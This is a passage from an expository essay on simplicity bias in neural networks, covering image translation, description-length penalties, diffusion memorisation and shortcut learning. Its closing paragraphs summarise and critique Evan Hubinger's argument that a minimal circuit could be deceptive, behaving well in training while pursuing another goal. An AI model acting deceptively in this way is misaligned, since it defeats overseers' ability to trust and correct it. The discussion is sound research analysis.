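where $\Pi_\parallel(x)$ is the part of the input that points in the direction of the training image and $\Pi_\perp(x)$ is the rest. $R$ is a random matrix left over from the initial weights. The first part comes out correctly and the rest turns into noise. So among fully connected networks, the shallowest produced noise, the deep ones drew the 7, and none learned the identity. They didn't learn it reliably even from 60,000 digits.

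What helps the convolutional network is that it applies the same small filter everywhere. For a one-layer network, the researchers bounded the average squared error, up to logarithmic factors, by

$$\frac{m\,(m/C-r)}{C},$$

where $m$ is the number of weights, $C$ is the number of colour channels and $r$ counts the linearly independent patches in the training image. A grey image has one channel, so a 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights. The image contains 784 patches, and if 25 of them are independent, the bound is zero and the filter has to be the identity. A fully connected layer has 614,656 weights and only 784 equations to determine them. This doesn't explain the five-layer networks, though, which had about 410,000 weights in each middle layer and still came close to the identity.

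Width had a different effect from depth, and narrower networks gave worse results. At five layers, networks with 1,024 channels per layer learned the identity well, while networks with three channels often lost the middle of the image, even though two channels are enough to represent the identity. Larger filters pushed networks towards the constant function, perhaps because they let information from the edges reach the centre in fewer layers.

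These results also bear on the DiscoGAN experiments, where extra layers may have made the network's narrowest point smaller. The convolutional networks here never shrank the image, but in an untrained 20-layer network, a simple classifier could no longer use the signal beyond about the sixth layer. A deep plain network can therefore lose usable information about the input without any bottleneck, which supports the idea that harder training explains part of the DiscoGAN results on faces. When trained on 60,000 digits instead of one, a 20-layer network learned a reasonable approximation to the identity. More data solved the problem here because each training image came with the correct output.

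### Limits on the code

A bottleneck can also produce memorisation, so narrowing a network doesn't necessarily prevent it, even though a narrower network can carry less information. An autoencoder has memorised its training images if it returns one of them, or something close to it, when given a new image. Zhang and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler that linked memorisation in convolutional autoencoders to downsampling, the step that reduces an image's height and width.

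In content transfer, a narrow code is meant to separate what two sets of images share from what only one set has. For example, to add the glasses from one photograph to the face in another, a network can use one code for the face and a second for the glasses. If the second code is large enough to hold a whole photograph, the network can put everything there and ignore the first. Reconstruction would still be perfect, but transferring the "glasses" would replace the entire face. If the second code is too small for the whole image, storing the face in the first code improves reconstruction. *Emerging Disentanglement in Auto-Encoder Based Unsupervised Image Content Transfer* (2020) uses a limited encoder for this purpose. Its theory is part of Galanti's doctoral research, so it extends the original line of work and doesn't test it independently. It also limits the amount of information in a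 code rather than the number of layers, so a success here would be little evidence about depth.

### Penalising the length of the description

Other researchers apply the minimum description length principle to the network itself. They look for the network $H$ with the lowest

$$|H|+|D:H| ,$$

the bits for the network plus the bits for the data $D$ given its predictions. They have tested this on formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. In the language $a^nb^n$, for example, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network sees a finite sample and has to predict each next symbol. Many rules fit the sample, including a list of the strings in it.

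Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that, for one simple formal language, the correct solution isn't an optimum of the usual training objectives. This was still true when they penalised the absolute values ($L_1$) or squares ($L_2$) of the weights, stopped training early, or randomly switched off units. The correct solution was an optimum when they used the description-length objective.

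Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages. Their code for a network lists its units, activations and connections, and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of $1/10$ takes few bits to write, while $0.02234$, or $1117/50{,}000$, takes many although it is smaller. The code therefore measures something that weight penalties and layer counts miss, since even a tiny weight can hold a lot of information in its decimal places.

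For each language, the researchers started from a network that already followed the rule exactly, with the right probabilities. A genetic algorithm then changed the network at random and kept the versions that scored best. The experiment therefore tests whether the search keeps the exact rule under each objective, which is easier than finding it. The table's last four columns show how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

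| Language | Bits in the exact network | Bits after the length penalty | Length penalty | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Addition formulas | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
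| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The length penalty did best on every language. The version without a penalty still limited networks to three times the length of the exact network. For the first three languages, the penalty produced a network that was the same length as the exact one and made almost the same predictions.

It didn't always keep the exact rule, however. For parentheses and brackets, it replaced the exact network with an approximation 252 bits shorter, whose slightly worse predictions added about 9 bits on the training data. By the objective's standard, that was an improvement. For toy English, the shorter network gave zero probability to a symbol that the language allows. With roughly 29 times as much data, the objective would have favored the exact network for parentheses and brackets, because the penalty for worse predictions grows with the sample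 and the length of the network doesn't. In unpaired translation, more data would never correct a mistaken preference for the simpler of two solutions that both fit perfectly.

It is unknown whether this works in ordinary training. Description length isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. When Abudy and colleagues took networks that followed the rule exactly and trained them by gradient descent with $L_1$, $L_2$ or no penalty, the networks drifted away from the rule and did worse on the test. They also report that earlier runs with the description-length penalty found perfect networks for several languages, but that the search failed on parentheses and brackets.

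Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the simplicity hypothesis. They fixed the architecture of the exact network and let the genetic algorithm change only the weights. Without any penalty on the weights, the gap from the optimum fell from 13.0% to 0.2% for $a^nb^n$ and from 15.1% to 1.3% for matched parentheses. For these languages, a small architecture gave most of the benefit of the length penalty. But the researchers had to know the right architecture beforehand, and every run started with the right weights.

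## Do large networks find simple solutions without being kept small?

Abudy and colleagues kept their networks simple by penalizing every bit or by fixing a small architecture. Most people who train neural networks do neither. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that did best on new examples had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that fit the data. That study used supervised learning, where the simplicity hypothesis allows for large networks, but today's generative models are also very large.

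One possible explanation is that a large network can represent complicated functions but rarely learns them. If the architecture or training already favours simple functions, choosing a small network may be unnecessary.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for such a preference in untrained networks. Their network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits gives the network's output for every combination. That makes $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

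If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The function in place $r$ on the list of the most common ones had a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{0.011}{r},$$

so the most common function accounted for roughly 1% of the draws. All the common functions had strings that compress well, such as 128 zeros in a row.

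A general result about maps from inputs to outputs predicts this pattern:

$$P(f)\le2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every function. If $a=1$, ten extra bits of description lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000. The result doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any bias must take this form. The evidence for the bias itself comes from the draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show only about ten of them, and the rest is extrapolation.

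They also turned the bias into a PAC-Bayes guarantee. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that a random network gets all $m$ training labels right. If training picks among the networks that fit in proportion to their probability under random weights, the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln(1/P(U))+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With two labels and no bias, $P(U)=2^{-m}$ and the bound is about one half, which is guessing. If random networks are biased enough towards the true labels that $P(U)=2^{-m/10}$, then 10,000 examples bring the bound down to about 7%. The capacity of the network doesn't appear in the formula.

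### Weakening the bias

This doesn't yet show that the bias is why large networks work, because they might have some other useful property. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias. They used a ten-layer tanh network with the same seven inputs. When the initial weights of such a network have a large standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the network becomes chaotic, and random draws favour simple functions less strongly. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of input values and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly.

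When the target function was simple, networks with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer mistakes than networks with $\sigma_w=8$. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. When the target was very complicated, all three did badly.

The networks with $\sigma_w=8$ were still strongly biased toward simple functions, and were about $10^{25}$ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. This bias wasn't enough to make simple functions common, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. With $\sigma_w=1$, as $K$ increases, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions rises, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. With $\sigma_w=8$, one of the simplest functions has a probability of only about $3\times10^{-14}$,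 and the complicated functions are together far more likely.

Another experiment comes close to testing whether a network has to be small. Mingard and colleagues set a limit on complexity and discarded every learned function above it. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose beyond that, the random learner's error grew steadily, but the error of the network with $\sigma_w=1$ hardly changed, because it rarely learned complicated functions even when the limit allowed them. A limit on capacity therefore greatly helps a learner with no preference among functions but adds little if the learner already prefers simple ones.

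The researchers also used the bias of untrained networks to predict how complex the functions learned in training would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that a function of that complexity fits the training data. The result matched the distribution of complexity in trained networks well, so on this problem most of the preference for simple functions exists before training starts.

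The evidence on real images is less complete. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), tanh networks did worse on handwritten digits and small photographs as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers rose, since both push the network towards chaos. But the problem was too large to compute the full prediction. The researchers also couldn't make the bias towards simplicity much stronger than it already was, so we don't know whether a stronger bias would help.

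### What the bias leaves open

Unpaired translation has no labels, so the bias toward simple solutions would also have to determine the alignment between the two domains. For a fully connected network, this can fail completely.

Suppose that domain $A$ is the round Gaussian from earlier, and that we draw the entries of the first weight matrix $W_1$ independently from a bell curve with mean zero. For any rotation $Q$, the matrix $W_1Q$ has the same distribution as $W_1$, so a random network is as likely to compute $h\circ Q$ as $h$. Both also fit equally well, as before, so the bias gives every rotated alignment the same weight, however strongly it favours simple functions. Similarly, if the target distribution is symmetric around zero, flipping the signs of the last layer turns $h$ into its mirror image $-h$, which fits equally well and is equally likely.

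Convolutions and skip connections break this tie because they treat some directions differently from others. But this favors particular alignments, and it would make the same difference in a small network.

### Deeper networks and lower rank

Depth itself can create a kind of simplicity. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, studied the embedding, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each input. They put the similarities between the embeddings of different inputs into a matrix, scaled its singular values $s_i$ to add up to 1, and calculated the effective rank

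$$\rho=-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i .$$

If $k$ directions matter equally and the others not at all, $\rho=\ln k$. This is 0 for one direction and about 2.3 for ten.

In random networks with 32 units per layer, the effective rank fell as the number of layers rose from 1 to 16. Deeper networks also had a lower effective rank after training, even when all the networks fit the training data perfectly. The pattern held across several activation functions and training methods, including an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. One reason is that multiplying matrices cannot raise the rank, and each multiplication tends to make the strongest directions more dominant.

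Extra layers normally let a network compute more functions, which makes it hard to tell what depth does by itself. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each linear step of an image classifier with a product of several matrices. The new network has more layers of weights but can compute exactly the same functions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.2% with two matrices per step and 63.5% with four, then fell to 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, which is much larger, the gain was 1.8 points for an eight-layer network and 0.4 for an 18-layer one. In networks with 34 or more layers, the extra matrices made the results worse.

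So depth can change which function a network learns without changing which functions it can compute. The simplicity hypothesis considers only the second effect.

A bias toward low rank doesn't always help. When the researchers trained ReLU networks to imitate linear functions, shallow ones succeeded, while deep ones failed even on the training data if the function had a high rank. This could be a problem for image translation, because an invertible mapping has to preserve every dimension of the input. Even a mapping that leaves the image unchanged has full rank. Another possible explanation for why the deep DiscoGAN networks lost the face is therefore that their embeddings were too simple to hold it. Huh and colleagues didn't test translation, and they claim only that deep networks have simpler embeddings, not that they compute simpler functions.

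### Do deep classifiers act like shallow ones?

Five years after proposing the simplicity hypothesis, Tomer Galanti was arguing that deep classifiers find shallow solutions on their own. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how many of its layers a classifier needs. Write $f_i(x)$ for the output of layer $i$ and $\mu_{i,c}$ for the average of that output over the training images of class $c$. We can classify an image at layer $i$ by picking the nearest class centre:

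$$\hat h_i(x)=\arg\min_c\|f_i(x)-\mu_{i,c}\| .$$

The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training images. After that layer, the classes are already in separate clusters.

The researchers trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-centre rule was almost perfect on the training images from the eighth layer onwards. Adding layers barely changed the effective depth. The same was true for images of digits and clothing. But in a ten-layer network trained on digits, randomising 2% of the labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 10.

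This is good evidence that extra layers contribute little when the labels follow a simple pattern. But effective depth describes a particular network on its training data, and two networks that compute the same function can have different effective depths. The later layers may still change the output for new images.

The three researchers built a risk bound on the contrast between true and random labels. Split the labelled data into two halves of $m$ examples, $S_1$ and $S_2$, train on $S_1$, and guess that the network will get a share $p$ of $S_2$ wrong. Now change $pm$ of the labels in $S_2$ at random, call the result $\tilde S_2$, and let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest depth at which any network can separate the classes in $S_1$ and $\tilde S_2$ together. If the trained network made more than $pm$ random-looking mistakes, its predictions would amount to fitting at least that many random labels,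 which should take a depth of at least $d_{\min}$. An effective depth below $d_{\min}$ is therefore a sign that the guess was high enough. The bound is

$$\mathbb E[\text{error}]\le\Pr\big[\bar d\ge d_{\min}\big]+(1+\alpha)\,p+\delta_1+\delta_2 .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the effective depth averaged over random initial weights, and $\alpha$ is the slack in the guess. The last two terms cover the chance that the mistakes aren't spread evenly or that fitting more random labels doesn't take more depth.

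For digits, the bound was 10%, compared with a true error of 0.75%. For clothing it was 20%, compared with 10%, and for 16-layer networks on CIFAR-10 it was 66%, compared with 27%. Standard bounds for the same networks were all vacuous, ranging from about 4,000 to more than $10^{35}$. Most of them also grew quickly with depth. The new bound didn't, which *Comparative Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents as its main advantage.

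These numbers are less reliable than they look. For digits, the bound equals the guess of 10%, so it must leave out the slack and both terms for failed assumptions. With a guess of 7.5%, the bound rises to 47.5%. Training can also overestimate $d_{\min}$, as it can any minimal depth, which makes the bound too low. Anyone who has the labels for $S_2$ could instead count the network's mistakes there. The bound is more interesting as an explanation of why depth does no harm than as a way to measure the error.

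The explanation is hard to extend to unpaired translation, which has no classes to separate. If deep translation networks also settled on shallow solutions by themselves, the alignment shouldn't have failed at ten layers in the 2017 experiments. Either the bias toward shallow solutions depends on labels, or something other than the larger set of possible functions caused the failure.

### When do diffusion models memorise?

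Diffusion models are a better place to look, because they can learn from images alone. They generate an image by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. During training, a network $f$ receives images with added noise of strength $\sigma$ and learns to recover the originals. For a training set $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the function with the lowest possible average squared error is

$$f(y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}} ,$$

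a weighted average of the training images. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the nearest image gets nearly all the weight. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces and then gave both the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced those images, and with 1,000 they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, both networks generated nearly the same face, which was in neither training set, though a few samples of starting noise still led to different faces.

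The network's size may explain part of this. It had 7.6 million parameters. At 6,400 pixels per face, 1,000 faces have 6.4 million pixels and 100,000 have 640 million, so the network may have been too small to store the larger set.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, separated the effects of network size and training time. They used 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images of faces and counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with four million parameters could generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. It began to memorise after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. If training stops between those two points, the network generates new faces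 even though it is capable of memorising the training images.

Wider networks did both things sooner. The rules that the researchers fitted to their results give roughly these times for 1,000 images:

| Parameters | Good images after | Memorising after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 190,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
| 4 million | 94,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| 16 million | 47,000 steps | 150,000 steps |

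The ratio between the two times depends on the number of images, not the network's width. Memorising still took longer with more images when every step used the whole training set, so repetition isn't the cause of the delay.

The researchers explain this with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Its error splits into independent parts, each shrinking as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ with training time $\tau$ and its own rate $\lambda$. The parts with large $\lambda$ describe the smooth overall distribution, so the network learns them first. The parts with small $\lambda$ describe the gaps between individual training images, and the time to learn them grows in proportion to the number of images, $n$. If there are more images than the network can store, it never memorises them.

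The experiments cover only a 16-fold range in size, and they use small images and a simpler training method than most diffusion models do. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which much larger systems, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, memorised and reproduced some of their training images.

### Does this contradict the simplicity hypothesis?

These results contradict the broad idea that unsupervised learning works only if the network is too small to represent a bad solution. Stopping training early also limits what the network learns, but it restricts training time and allows any number of layers.

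The diffusion results don't contradict the narrower claim about alignment, because training a diffusion model is a different problem. With unlimited images, only one denoising function has the lowest loss, so more data rules out the wrong ones. More data doesn't rule out wrong mappings in unpaired translation, so two large networks trained on separate photographs could learn the same wrong mapping.

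An image generator also has no right alignment to find, because it doesn't matter which face comes from which noise. Rotating the noise before generating changes the face that each starting point produces, but the generator is exactly as good as before. The density-preserving maps that ruin a translation therefore do no harm here, so the success of very large generators is little evidence that large networks would find the right translation.

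The experiments on faces show that these networks favour images in which neighbouring pixels belong together. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks clean up an image by keeping wave-like patterns that follow its edges and smooth areas, and by shrinking everything else, which suits photographs. When they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, the networks did much worse, although the best possible denoiser would do equally well because it could undo the shuffle first. Counting layers doesn't capture this preference, since a shuffle needs no layers. Not all large networks share the preference. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for these patterns in convolutional diffusion models but not in transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

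### When the simple solution is the wrong one

In the examples so far, simplicity has mostly helped. But it can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, an easy feature that usually accompanies the right answer, like the colour of the digits in Pagliardini and colleagues' experiment.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used artificial data to control two properties of each feature: how well it predicts the label (predictivity) and how easily the network can pick it up (availability). In the test of depth, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, where 0.5 would be chance. Relying on the core feature would have been more accurate, but the shortcut was 64 times as available, and the networks were biased towards it. With the data held fixed, deeper networks were more biased. Nonlinear activations also increased the bias.

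This may be a reason to prefer shallow networks in practice, but it is almost the opposite of the reason the simplicity hypothesis gives. The deeper networks went wrong by relying more on the easy feature, even though they were trained with labels, where an extra layer is supposed to be harmless.

Making a network narrower may not help it find a simpler solution. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that if the initial weights are small, the units of a two-layer network cluster around a few directions early in training, and these directions don't depend on the number of units. For some datasets, this bias toward simplicity gets stronger as training continues. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may work better on unfamiliar data, and their experiments on images support this.

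*Neural Redshift* (2024) found that the bias toward simple functions depends on common components such as ReLU, skip connections and layer normalisation. It measured the complexity of random networks in three ways: how rapidly the output varies, what order of polynomial describes it, and how well it compresses. ReLU networks kept the bias at any depth and any size of weights, which fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that the size of the weights hardly matters for ReLU. Other activations could weaken or remove the bias. This helped networks learn complicated functions such as modular arithmetic, where the result returns to zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, and it could also reduce their reliance on shortcuts.

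*Neural Redshift* concludes that matching the architecture's complexity to the target's helps, which seems similar to the idea of a "goldilock" network. But it calls such a match "hardly sufficient", because two architectures with the same average complexity can still be biased toward very different functions.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in the essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. A circuit is a network of elementary operations, and a deceptive one behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. If the most compact way to handle a wide range of problems is to include a general search for good strategies, and on some problem this search produces a deceptive strategy, then there is a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

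The argument shows only that such a task exists under these assumptions, not that such tasks are common. The premise that search is the most compact method is disputable, and ordinary training keeps the network's size fixed instead of looking for the smallest circuit. The proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it also applies to other unwanted behaviour that such a search might produce.
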